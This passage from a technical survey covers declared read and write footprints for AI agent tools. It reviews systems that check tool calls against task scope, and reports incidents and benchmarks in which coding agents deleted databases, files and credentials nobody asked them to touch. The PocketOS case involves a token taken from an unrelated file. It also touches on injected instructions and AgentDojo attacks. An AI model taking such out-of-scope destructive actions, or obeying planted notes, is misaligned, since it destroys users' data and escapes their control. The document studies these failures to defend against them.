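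A filter uses the contracts to select which tools an agent sees at each step. A contract that is too strict hides a tool the agent needs, and one that is too loose shows tools that don't belong at that step. Babu and Iyer checked 283 steps for which they knew the right tool. With Opus's contracts from documentation, that tool was visible in 84.1% of the steps, and with those that used traces, it was visible in all of them. The traces came mainly from successful runs of the benchmark's tasks, and the 283 steps came from correct runs of the same kind, so the perfect score may partly reflect that overlap. In full runs with four models, agents completed 98% of tasks with the learned contracts, 99% with the correct ones and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools.

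Unlike modifies clauses, these contracts don't rule out effects they leave unlisted. The agent uses the listed effects to determine what it can do next. In this benchmark, the contract for a calendar tool that also emails every attendee could omit the email and still be correct if no later step needed it. Babu and Iyer note that traces may miss rare behaviour, that their fixed vocabulary is itself a design problem, and that people should still review contracts for high-risk tools.

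### Possible, observed and permitted effects

Under good conditions, the two kinds of inference bound a tool's real effects from opposite sides:

    effects seen in traces  ⊆  effects the tool can have  ⊆  effects inferred from code

The second inclusion holds only if the analysis has all the code and considers every path. The first holds whenever the traces are accurate, but the gap between the two sets may be large. Suppose reserve cancels a conflicting booking, and a conflict arises in 1% of calls. If calls are independent, there is about a 60% chance that 50 traces contain no cancellation (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). Even a trace of a call with a conflict shows the cancellation only if it records other people's bookings as well as the new one.

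Neither side of the formula mentions what the user wants to permit. Someone who asks an agent to book a room probably doesn't want to cancel a colleague's meeting. An analysis of the service's code would show that the tool can do this, and the traces might suggest that it doesn't, but whether it *may* is up to the user. If a developer takes an inferred footprint as the limit on a program, the limit permits whatever the program already does, including its mistakes. Take a sorting procedure that also frees an unrelated cell f. Bi-abduction finds that the cell is missing and adds it to the precondition:

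    {list(x) * f ↦ −}  sort(x)  {list(x)}

The triple is valid, and the error is now part of the specification. A reader can recognise the error only by comparing the triple with an independent idea of what sorting should touch.

The same comparison would help with an agent's tools. Suppose a user permits one new entry in the room's calendar, but the inferred footprint of `reserve` includes existing entries. The operator can ask about the difference before the agent calls the tool, or look for a version that fails when the room is taken.

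## How would an agent's task specification state its footprint?

Comparing what a tool can do with what a user wants to permit requires two declarations. A *tool footprint* covers everything a call to the tool can read or write. The tool's maker declares it once, and it applies to every task. A *task footprint* covers what the agent is permitted to read or write for one task, and it has to come from the user or someone acting for them. The maker of a calendar tool knows that the tool can delete events, but not which event a particular user wants to delete.

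It is easy to mistake one for the other when an agent's permissions are a list of tools. If an operator allows an agent to use delete_event and nothing else, the agent may still delete any event in the calendar. A maker's warning that the tool is destructive doesn't settle the matter either, because some tasks need a deletion. In a program, the tool footprint would be the modifies clause of a procedure, and the task footprint would be the clause of the larger procedure that calls it. The check is JML's subset test for nested calls, extended to reads:

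    for every call:  reads(call) ⊆ reads(task)  and  writes(call) ⊆ writes(task)

### Cancelling a meeting

Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel Thursday's budget meeting and let everyone invited know. The footprints need names for parts of the calendar and the mail system. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use patterns that take their details from a call's arguments. Their tool update_event, for example, reads and writes event:{event_id}, while find_events reads event:*, where the star stands for every event. In the same notation, the tools for this task might have these footprints:

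    find_events(title, day)    reads event:*             writes nothing
    delete_event(event_id)     reads event:{event_id}    writes event:{event_id}
    send_email(to, text)       reads nothing             writes inbox:{to}

If the meeting is event 812 and the people invited are Ben and Cleo, the task footprint is

    reads   event:*
    writes  event:812, inbox:ben, inbox:cleo

The checker compares each call's patterns with these, which takes no theorem proving:

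| Call | Write footprint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| find_events("Budget", Thursday) | nothing | allowed |
| send_email(ben, ...) | inbox:ben | allowed |
| send_email(dana, ...) | inbox:dana | refused |
| delete_event(812) | event:812 | allowed |
| delete_event(ID still unknown) | event:* | refused |

The last row applies when the agent submits a plan in which delete_event takes whatever ID the search returns. That ID is still unknown when the checker examines the plan. Kovalenko and Redchych's rule replaces an unknown argument with a wildcard, so the footprint widens to every event and no longer fits inside the task's. If the checker waits until the search has returned 812, the call passes, but the checker can no longer reject a bad plan before any of it has run.

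The user doesn't know the number 812 either. They mean an expression: the one event called "Budget" on Thursday, and the inboxes of everyone invited to it. The system has to evaluate this expression before the agent changes anything, as JML does with its clauses, because once the agent has deleted the event, the list of people invited may be gone. Evaluating it first is also more secure. The task lets the agent write to event 812, so if the checker looked up the list afresh at each call, the agent could add Dana to the event and then email her.

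Some of the conventions for programs need to change for agents. Dafny lets a procedure create objects without listing them, but a new email is an effect the user cares about. The pattern therefore treats each inbox as an existing location that sending a message changes. Mailing lists are a form of alias, so if the agent writes to "finance-team", the checker has to expand the name into individual inboxes before comparing them with the task footprint.

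The task footprint also can't be more precise than the tools allow. A user may want the agent to see only Thursday's appointments, but the declared footprint of find_events is the whole calendar, so the search would fail the check. The user must either find a different tool or accept the wider read. The check also relies on the tool's maker to declare its footprint correctly. If delete_event also sends cancellation notices, as many calendar services do, its full footprint includes the inboxes of the people invited. If the maker leaves those out, every call passes the check and Ben and Cleo are told about the cancellation twice.

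If the agent also has a tool called run_shell, which runs any command, the tool's accurate footprint is everything the agent's account can reach, including all the account's files and any service whose password it has stored. No call to run_shell fits inside the task footprint above, even if the command would only delete event 812, because the checker can't generally work out what a command will do from its text. Widening the task footprint to match would remove the limit altogether. An operator could instead confine the account to one directory. The tool's footprint would then be that directory, and a task that permits changes there could use it.

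### Training a model on declared effects

Kovalenko and Redchych built their patterns into EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. Each tool has one of four effect classes, and each class implies a rule for the agent.

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | computes a result from its arguments alone | turn "next Friday" into a date | skip it if the value is already known |
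| Read | reads state and changes nothing | find events | don't repeat it unless a write has come in between |
| Write | makes a change that a later call can correct | move an event | read the state first |
| Destructive | makes a change that nobody can take back | delete an event, send an email | propose it and wait for confirmation |

The boundary between "write" and "destructive" depends on the consequences of the call. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. A separate flag records whether a second identical call has any further effect.

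A program checks each run by replaying the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the office, so no person or model has to judge it. The run is *effect-safe* if the user confirmed every destructive call, the agent read each piece of state before changing it, and it didn't repeat any write that has a further effect the second time. The program also fails the task if anything outside its goal has changed, which amounts to a task footprint for writes. However, the software that generates the tasks sets this limit, and the program applies it only after the run. Before any training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed unrelated items in 10% of the basic office tasks.

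Kovalenko and Redchych then trained the model on correct runs from the office, mixed with public examples of tool use. They also tested it on harder office tasks, which included new kinds of request and some irrelevant tools, and on a simulated shop whose 17 tools never appeared in training. The first three columns of figures show the share of tasks completed. The last column shows how many payments, cancellations and refunds across 547 shop tasks the user had not confirmed.

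| Version of Qwen3-4B | Office | Harder office | Shop | Unconfirmed calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| After training | 99.2% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Trained with effects in the tool descriptions | 99.2% | 81.2% | 83.9% | 19 |
| Trained to decline when no tool fits | 99.0% | 83.0% | 73.9% | 64 |

Training made the model more careful with familiar tools but less careful in the shop. The untrained model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and other destructive calls in 498 office tasks, and an early trained version made none. But when asked to buy something in the shop, the trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks, and paid again when the user objected to the wording of the answer. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed calls rising from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39.

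Kovalenko and Redchych think the models had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools. The models were normally given each tool's name, description and parameters, but not its declared effect. Adding the effect to the description, and renaming the office tools in a third of the office training runs, reduced the unconfirmed calls from 24 to 19, which could be chance. A checker outside the model avoids this problem because it can look up a tool's class, even if the tool is new to it, and hold a destructive call until the user confirms it, provided that the tool's maker has declared the class.

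### What tool makers declare today

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to third-party tools. Since March 2025, a tool can carry four optional true-or-false annotations, which indicate whether it is read-only, destructive, idempotent (a repeated call has no further effect) and open-world (it deals with things outside its own system). These annotations are only hints, and the protocol doesn't enforce them.

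None of the four annotations can name a resource. A tool that deletes one event and a tool that clears the entire calendar would have the same annotations, although the first tool's write footprint is event:{event_id} and the second's is event:*. The read-only annotation is more useful because, if accurate, it amounts to an empty write footprint. But a checker that accepts it relies on the tool maker, who may be careless or hostile.

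Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted how often tool makers use the annotations. In July 2026 they requested the tool list from every remote server in the official MCP registry. Of 9,234 servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. One publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and set all four fields on each, so the table also gives the figures without that publisher.

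| Share of tools | All | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Destructive or not, on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The third row matters most for a checker, because only tools that can write can be destructive. About one tool in eight has an annotation for this. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so their census can't show how many annotations are true. It also leaves out servers that run only on the user's own machine. A tool's maker could describe its full footprint in the tool's description or input format, but Trofimov and Novikov point out that such arrangements are specific to each tool, so software would have to handle each one separately.

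### Rules about calls and limits on change

Several recent systems let developers set formal rules for which tools an agent may call, in what order and with what arguments. These rules limit what the agent can change only if they cover every tool and each tool does no more than its arguments indicate.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule language called Agent-C. One of its rules lets a customer-service agent open an order only after identifying the user, and only if the order belongs to that user. Agent-C checks ownership with a *state projection*, a function supplied by the tool's developers that reads the tool's state just before a call without modifying it. For the budget meeting, a developer could supply a projection invited(event, person) and require it to be true of every email's recipient. On a benchmark of customer-service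 tasks, this kind of enforcement raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%, while the share of tasks it completed within the rules rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

A set of Agent-C rules leaves any tool that no rule mentions unrestricted, just as a postcondition, read loosely, allows changes to anything it doesn't mention. The projections don't fill this gap, because they show the state before the call and so can't reveal that the call will change something else.

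*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs, and adds rules about sequences of calls. The agent writes a plan in a small language, and Dafny checks it before any tool runs. A monitor then blocks calls that would break a rule. The paper reports no violations across 207 tasks and four models. Dafny has modifies clauses, but the tool contracts don't use the idea. The verifier tracks the plan's own variables and a log of its calls, not the database behind the tools. A booking tool can therefore satisfy its contract even if it also cancels someone else's reservation.

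*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* describes a gate that checks each proposed action against declared conditions on files, such as their location, owner and age. In a small trial, 18 unsafe actions were inserted into an agent's runs. The gate blocked 12, compared with 5 for a list of forbidden patterns. All six misses came from the declarations. Five were deletions allowed by the task's limit of five, and the sixth moved a recently modified file, which was allowed because the declaration for the move command had no condition on age. These misses don't affect the proof that every approved action meets its declared conditions. The paper only outlines its extensions to separation logic and rely-guarantee reasoning, which would be closer to a footprint.

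*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a task footprint. A model turns the user's request into a contract with four parts: the effects the task may have, the steps it must complete, the permitted source of each important argument, and the conditions that show a step has succeeded. The contract forbids anything outside the permitted effects, so it has the tight reading. For the meeting, it could allow one deletion and limit emails to the people invited, with their addresses left blank until the agent looks up the event. The calendar may then supply the addresses, but text in the calendar can't add a new kind of action. When a value must be chosen from a list, a fixed rule chooses it, because *TraceGrant* doesn't accept the model's own choice as authority.

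On the AgentDojo benchmark, none of 949 attacks succeeded against an agent using TraceGrant, compared with 9.6% against the same agent without a defence. Without attacks, the agent completed 80.7% of tasks with TraceGrant and 85.3% without it. Liao and colleagues also submitted 82 unauthorized calls directly to the part that enforces the contract, and it rejected them all. When they kept the contract but removed the check on individual calls, the rejection rate for the same calls fell to 11.4%.

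The contract still describes effects through tools and their arguments. TraceGrant checks afterwards that the tool received the approved arguments and returned the expected result, but it would miss a side effect that appears in neither. TraceGrant also limits what the agent changes and leaves the confidentiality of what the agent reads to other systems. A complete check would combine a contract like TraceGrant's with read and write footprints like EffectWorld's.

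### Who writes the task footprint?

Few users would write out patterns for every request, so a model will often have to derive them. TraceGrant's compiler takes only the request and a fixed list of tools as input, and it finishes before the agent reads any outside text, so an injected instruction can't influence the contract. Liao and colleagues compared its contracts for AgentDojo's 97 tasks with those two independent annotators had written. Eighty-six matched, six differed only in form, five were too narrow and none was too wide.

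Zero errors in 97 tasks is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be about 3%. The annotators could also consult the benchmark's official solutions, so each task had a settled answer, which ordinary requests may lack. "Take care of this email" could mean answering, archiving or deleting it, and a footprint for the wrong goal would allow the wrong calls.

Suresh Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, tested seven models on 120 artificial tasks. A system that always acted on its best guess pursued the wrong goal in 19.4% of runs. When it could ask the user about unclear requests, that rate fell to 2.5%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 80.1% to 97.0%. The tasks included ambiguous requests by design, so these rates don't predict how often real requests would go wrong. Kovalenko and Redchych's trained models never asked which of two contacts with the same name the user meant,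 and in one set of 45 scheduling tasks, a trained model invited the wrong person 22 times.

Rules that apply to every task in a business can be written more carefully. He et al. have a model draft them from a policy document, then a person checks the policy clause by clause to confirm that each enforceable rule about changing data has a formal counterpart. This effort is practical because the same rules serve many tasks, whereas a footprint for one meeting justifies at most a few seconds of someone's attention.

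The user could use those seconds to approve a summary, such as "Delete 'Budget', Thursday 10:00. Email Ben and Cleo." They would make one decision before the agent starts instead of one for each call, and a person can spot a wrong name in the summary. These studies don't show how well people would spot such mistakes. TraceGrant can pause a call whose contents look dangerous and ask the user to approve it, but the benchmarks had no user, so the paused calls never ran. EffectWorld's user was a script that confirmed whatever the agent proposed, which tests whether the agent asks but not whether a person would notice a mistake.

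Some tasks turn out to need more than anyone expected. During a run, new information can only fill in the blanks in TraceGrant's contract or narrow it, and the system refuses any call that would go beyond it. This protects against injected instructions, but a contract that is too narrow can make a legitimate task impossible. Claim Plane, the system for coordinating coding agents, had the same limitation, and neither system provides evidence of how well a revision procedure would work.

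Suppose the agent finds a note in event 812 saying that room 4 is reserved for the meeting and somebody should release it. Releasing the room would write to room:4, which the footprint doesn't include. The agent should ask the user instead of acting on the note, because anyone who can edit the event could have written it. If the user agrees, the system adds only room:4 to the footprint, and only for this task. The agent should do its reading and ask for any extension to the footprint before its first destructive call. If it has already deleted the event and emailed Ben and Cleo, the user can no longer decide to keep the meeting after learning about the room.

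## What have coding agents done to state their task did not name?

Most coding agents work without a task footprint and must infer from the request what they may change. In 2026 several users reported that an agent had destroyed state they had not mentioned in their request, and researchers began to count how often agents do this in tests.

### A volume at PocketOS

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes one case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it ran into credentials that didn't match. To fix the mismatch, it deleted a disk storage volume that held live customer data at Railway, PocketOS's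 hosting company.

The deletion took a single request with two important parts: a token, which works like a password for programs, and the volume's identifier, a string starting 3d2c42fb. Crane says that the agent found the token in a file unrelated to the task, and that he had created it only to add and remove web domains. The identifier doesn't show whether a volume belongs to staging or to the live system. Nor does it show that deleting the volume affects its backups as well. In the notation used for the budget meeting, the tool's footprint should have been

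    volumeDelete(id)    writes volume:{id}, backups:{id}

A task footprint limited to staging would have included neither. If the footprint had also covered reads, the agent would have failed the check earlier, when it opened the file with the token.

Railway recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, and Crane confirmed this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Before the recovery, the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and on Saturday people arrived to collect rental cars but the companies had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) had reported the three months of data as permanently lost. Tom's Hardware had seen no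 statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the request, the token on the user's machine and the deletion of a production volume. He adds that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. The details of the task and of where the agent found the token come from Crane's account.

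Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how narrowly a Railway token can be restricted. Crane writes that tokens can't be limited to one operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single project that a user can restrict to one environment, and says that the token in this incident had access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens limit where a program may act, but he mentions no limit on what it may do there. Even a narrower token, created to manage the live system's domains, might therefore have been able to delete that system's data.

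Railway also changed how deletion works. It kept volumes deleted in the dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions through the API, the interface for other software, took effect at once. A Railway employee explained this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Abdelwahab says that API deletions now have the same delay, but the change may not cover everything. When Subham later asked for a deleted project back in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, the reply was that deletions from the command line or the API are immediate and permanent.

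Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied with a list of principles it had violated. The reply is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, whether or not it matches what led to the deletion. The rule the agent quoted is more informative. It forbids destructive commands in git, the program that records versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command. The agent plainly went against the rule's purpose, but a list of forbidden commands doesn't prohibit anything it leaves out.

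### A state file and a folder link

Two other incidents in 2026 also involved a short name that stood for a large amount of state. In the DataTalks.Club case, reported in March, an agent ran the destroy command of Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. The command removes whatever Terraform has recorded in a state file, so it doesn't have to name a server or a database. This state file covered two sites.

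In September an agent deleted about 48,000 files through Windows junctions, which are folders that lead to other folders. A deletion that follows a junction destroys files stored elsewhere, so the path in the command may look nothing like their real location.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in 2025. Another case, in July 2026, involved the database platform Supabase. Collections of incidents can't show how often this happens, because people report lost databases but not tasks that go well, so the total number of tasks is unknown.

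### Counting out-of-scope actions

Qu and colleagues built the benchmark Overeager-Bench to measure how often coding agents do things their task did not call for. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder with five files: two project files, two junk files, and .env.old, which holds the only copy of the live system's credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

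The designers decide in advance what each request authorizes. An action is overeager if it is not authorized and either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as the folder for login keys. Each scenario therefore has a kind of task footprint, and a program checks the agent's actions against it after the run. In practice the program checks for specific traps, such as the deletion of .env.old, so it misses any other out-of-scope change.

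The benchmark has 500 scenarios of 24 kinds. A scenario qualifies only if a script that imitates a reckless agent sets off more of its traps than a script that imitates a careful one. Only five of the 505 candidates failed, and all five were duplicates.

Qu and colleagues did about 7,500 runs with four products and six models, with confirmation prompts switched off. The table shows the share of runs that set off at least one trap, for the three models they tested in every product.

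| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model, Sonnet 4.6, went out of scope about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, so OpenHands didn't get its low rates by doing less, though those rates leave out runs that timed out. Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as a framework that asks before it continues, and the other three as permissive. But they had turned off OpenHands's confirmation mode too, so the runs don't show which part of its design made the difference.

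Two people reviewed 50 of the runs, including 25 that the program had flagged. They upheld 19 of the flags and found no cases that the program had missed. The false alarms were concentrated in scenarios about programs that interfere with each other's files, where a check could succeed because it had no files to inspect. The larger limitation is that every scenario's folder was deliberately set up with things an agent might be tempted to destroy. The 12.8% rate applies to these folders, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the ones people work in.

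### Does stating the scope help?

Qu and colleagues also ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with two versions of each request. The versions were identical except that one had a section headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the agent was allowed to do.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the statement | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
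| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A short section stating the scope prevented most of the damage, so a user could conclude that tasks should include one. Qu and colleagues conclude instead that a benchmark doesn't measure judgement if it states the scope, because an agent given the statement stops inferring the limits and checks its actions against the text.

Both may be right. If the user has written that .env.old is off limits, it doesn't matter to them why the agent leaves it alone. But if the user forgot to mention a file, an agent that understands the purpose of the limits would protect it too, while one that matches text might treat its absence from a list of prohibitions as permission. The paired runs can't distinguish the two kinds of agent because each request had either the full statement or none, but a test with a deliberately incomplete statement could. A footprint is less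 prone to this problem because it also excludes whatever the user forgot.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. When the researchers repeated the MiniMax-M2.7 runs without the statement, the overeager rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the 500 main scenarios, which also vary four other features, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 11.8% of runs with an explicit limit and 14.4% with none, a gap that chance could easily explain. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the larger effect as an upper bound.

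An explicit limit can also fail. In one such scenario, OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted a folder as "temporary leftover cleanup". The folder contained a README marked "do not delete" and a database script that the company needed for compliance.

### Ordinary tasks in real repositories

Agents also make unrequested changes when a task isn't designed to provoke them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 7,400 small tasks based on 115 real code repositories. In each task, the agent has to write a function, delete or move something, or run or test a function. The evaluation compares the files before and after the task, and a language model checks the log for changes to the wider environment, such as newly installed packages.

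Do and colleagues tested OpenHands, smolagents and Agno with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All these models are from 2025, so current ones may behave differently. The highest rate in the study, 98.5%, is the share of runs in which one agent failed to read files it needed or read files it didn't need, so it doesn't measure damage. Another prominent figure, 50.5%, comes from function-completion tasks in which the agent altered the description that came with the function, which may be harmless.

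The figures for unrequested changes to files are lower but still substantial. When the task was only to run or test a function, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash modified existing files in 30% of runs and changed the environment in 53%. Do and colleagues attribute the file changes to a tool that combines reading and writing, so the agent keeps write access even when it only needs to read. In file-management tasks, smolagents with GPT-5 deleted something it shouldn't have in 24% of runs, and Claude Code in 12%.

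In one of these tasks, the researchers put a file from another project into a package and asked the agent to remove the file that didn't belong. Some agents didn't check which files the package used, and removed the wrong one. The request identified the file only by description, as in the budget meeting example, so a footprint would help only if someone worked out beforehand which file fit.

Do and colleagues then tried to reduce the problem in two ways. They added written rules to the prompt, and they built CODE-KIT, in which a second model picks a few rules and special-purpose tools for each task. One of these tools can change only a single function, so it has a much smaller footprint than a general file editor. Averaged over all 11 of the study's measures, the rules made almost no difference, while CODE-KIT cut the rate from 12.8% to 6.1% for smolagents and from 18.2% to 12.3% for OpenHands.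 Do and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough. The three measures that concern unrequested changes to existing files and the environment give a more mixed result:

| Agent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unrequested change | Neither | Written rules | CODE-KIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Existing file modified | 15.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | File deleted | 7.0% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
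| OpenHands | Environment changed | 26.2% | 17.6% | 16.4% |
| smolagents | Existing file modified | 5.3% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| smolagents | File deleted | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| smolagents | Environment changed | 6.5% | 8.3% | 7.4% |

With OpenHands, the written rules did nearly as well as CODE-KIT, partly because the agent could still use its ordinary editor or the shell instead of the special tools. With smolagents, the rules didn't help prevent deletions. The rules gave general advice, such as to inspect the relevant files first, and didn't state which files the agent could change, so these results don't settle whether a statement like the one in Overeager-Bench works.

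### Successful tasks with damage

An agent can do exactly what the user asked and still damage something else. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this harmful success in *VERIHARM-BENCH*. In their example, the user asks for a script that appends file2.txt to file1.txt and renumbers the lines, and that can be run several times without appending the same text again. The agent's script avoided repeating the text by emptying file2.txt after the merge.

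The script is correct on the loose reading of the request. A write footprint containing only file1.txt and the script would have ruled this solution out, and the agent would have needed another way to recognize text it had already merged.

To build the benchmark, Chen and colleagues started with 200 shell-scripting tasks that already had tests for a correct result. A language model made a small change to each request, either leaving something vague or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a second test to detect one particular kind of damage. An agent then attempted the task. If it produced a correct result and also caused the damage, the researchers kept the task. Otherwise the model tried again, with up to five attempts. The search gave 1,046 candidates. The two models that had written the changes, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also scored the candidates, and the best 150 became the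 benchmark. Four other models then attempted them:

| Model | Task completed | Completed with the damage | Completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

On average the models completed 95.1% of tasks and caused the damage while doing so in 58.2%. The second figure is weak evidence about ordinary work, because the benchmark contains only tasks on which some agent had already caused that damage. The search gives a better idea of how easy such tasks are to find. The first small change to the request was enough to make the agent cause the damage in 16.1% of the combinations of task and agent when Opus 4.7 wrote the changes, and in 21.1% when GPT-5.5 did. However, the search used weaker agents than the four in the table, and its rates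 include poorer candidates that were later removed.

The agents also had nobody to ask. An agent that stopped before submitting its work received an automatic message telling it to continue and use its best judgement. Three people reviewed 25 of the 150 tasks and rejected four. Possible reasons for rejection included an unrealistic request, damage that a user would expect, or a faulty test.

Other features of the benchmark make its rates too low. It checks for only one kind of damage per task, and only in the final state. If an agent opens a private folder to every user and later restores the permissions, the test won't detect it, and neither would any other before-and-after comparison.

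The four models in the table are more capable than the ones that built the benchmark, which suggests that capability alone doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI appears to have found something similar in a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release and that it had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

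## What follows when a tool reaches state the footprint cannot name?

The credentials file and the live database volume in those cases both had names, so a footprint could have excluded them. But a tool can also reach *unnamed state*, state that the specification's vocabulary cannot express. The tool may then do damage even if every call stays within its declared footprint.

### A state in two parts

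Let the whole state be a pair (v, u), where the specification can describe only v. Suppose that an agent looks after a small website. Here v consists of a draft and the published page, and u is 1 if the agent's login at the hosting company is live and 0 if it isn't. The agent has two tools:

    check      draft := corrected(draft);  u := 0
    publish    if u = 1 then page := draft

The spelling checker belongs to the hosting company and opens a session of its own, which ends the agent's login. The tools' declarations don't mention logins:

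    check      reads draft   writes draft   ensures  draft has no spelling mistakes
    publish    reads draft   writes page    ensures  page = draft

| Run, starting with a live login | Part of v that changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| check | draft | as declared |
| publish | page | as declared |
| check, then publish | draft | the page still shows the old text |

The sequence fails even though no call writes outside its footprint. The triple {true} publish {page = draft} is false if it has to hold for every value of u, because publish does nothing when u is 0. It is true if it has to hold only for the value u had when somebody tested the tool, but triples read this way no longer combine. Hoare logic lets a verifier join {P} C1 {Q} and {Q} C2 {R} into {P} C1; C2 {R}. This rule assumes that Q covers everything C2 needs, but Q can't mention the login, so check can end the login and leave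 Q true. A developer who tests each tool separately learns only that its triple holds for the value u had during the test.

The failure can occur only when one tool changes u and another tool's effect on v depends on u. If nothing changes u during the task, a test run at the start stays valid. Changes to u can't affect v if no tool's effect on v depends on u, which is noninterference with u as the secret and v as the public output.

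People may care about u even when that condition holds. Suppose publish also emails the site's 4,000 subscribers. If the agent publishes 30 small corrections in an afternoon, it sends 120,000 emails. No tool reads the subscribers' inboxes, so every postcondition about the page is true and every later call works. No test on v can reveal the emails, whereas a test can catch the lost login because the page didn't change.

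### How state escapes a name

State can lack a name for different reasons, and a longer vocabulary helps with some of them more than others.

| Kind of unnamed state | Example | What a name would take |
|---|---|---|
| An alias | a folder in the project that leads to another disk | finding out where each name leads |
| State inside a service | the login at the hosting company | a declaration from the service |
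| A resource that calls use up | money, disk space, a reviewer's attention | an amount, not a list of locations |
| Something created later | a backup that a colleague made this morning | a name whose meaning somebody keeps up to date |
| Other people's reactions | a customer who cancels after an email | a prediction |

With an alias, the specification may have a name for the state without anyone realizing that a second name refers to it too. If staging and the live system share a disk volume, "change only staging" permits changes to live data.

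The quota example showed that a resource needs a limit on its total use. Developers can count money and calls to a service, but attention is harder to count. If an agent asks a colleague to review 40 small changes, each request adds only one message to an inbox, but the reviews together take the colleague's whole day.

A dynamic frame can cover state created later if its owner updates the frame. A list with no owner to update it can't include a table added later.

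Reactions are different because the tool never writes to the state that changes. An email to Ben changes inbox:ben, and a footprint can include that. If Ben then cancels his train, he made that change himself, so no list of the tool's writes will contain the train ticket. A user can forbid the email or accept the risk.

### Paths and links

Coding agents refer to most of their state through file paths. An earlier section treated a file system as a heap whose addresses are paths, which is adequate for editing one file. *Local Reasoning about POSIX File Systems* (Gardner, Ntzik and Wright, 2014) explains why this model works badly for directories. (POSIX is an operating system standard that includes file commands.) If the heap contains a directory, it must also contain everything beneath it, at matching addresses, so renaming one directory changes the address of every file inside. Specifying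 directory moves in ordinary logic is also awkward. A command must not move a directory into itself, so the specifier needs a condition that the destination isn't inside the source. Two moves in a row already need three such conditions.

Their solution is to cut the tree into pieces. Suppose that the root contains a directory D and some other contents C, and that D contains only an empty directory A. In simplified notation, the proof splits

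    root[C + D[A[empty]]]

into two separate pieces:

    root[C + D[x]]   *   x, at the end of /D:  A[empty]

The x in the first piece marks a hole where the second piece belongs. The words "at the end of /D" stand for a *path promise*, which says that the second piece fits only a tree whose hole is in that position. The command that removes /D/A needs only the second piece, because the promise supplies the location. Removing A and putting the pieces back together gives root[C + D[empty]]. The frame rule guarantees that C is unchanged, whatever it contains.

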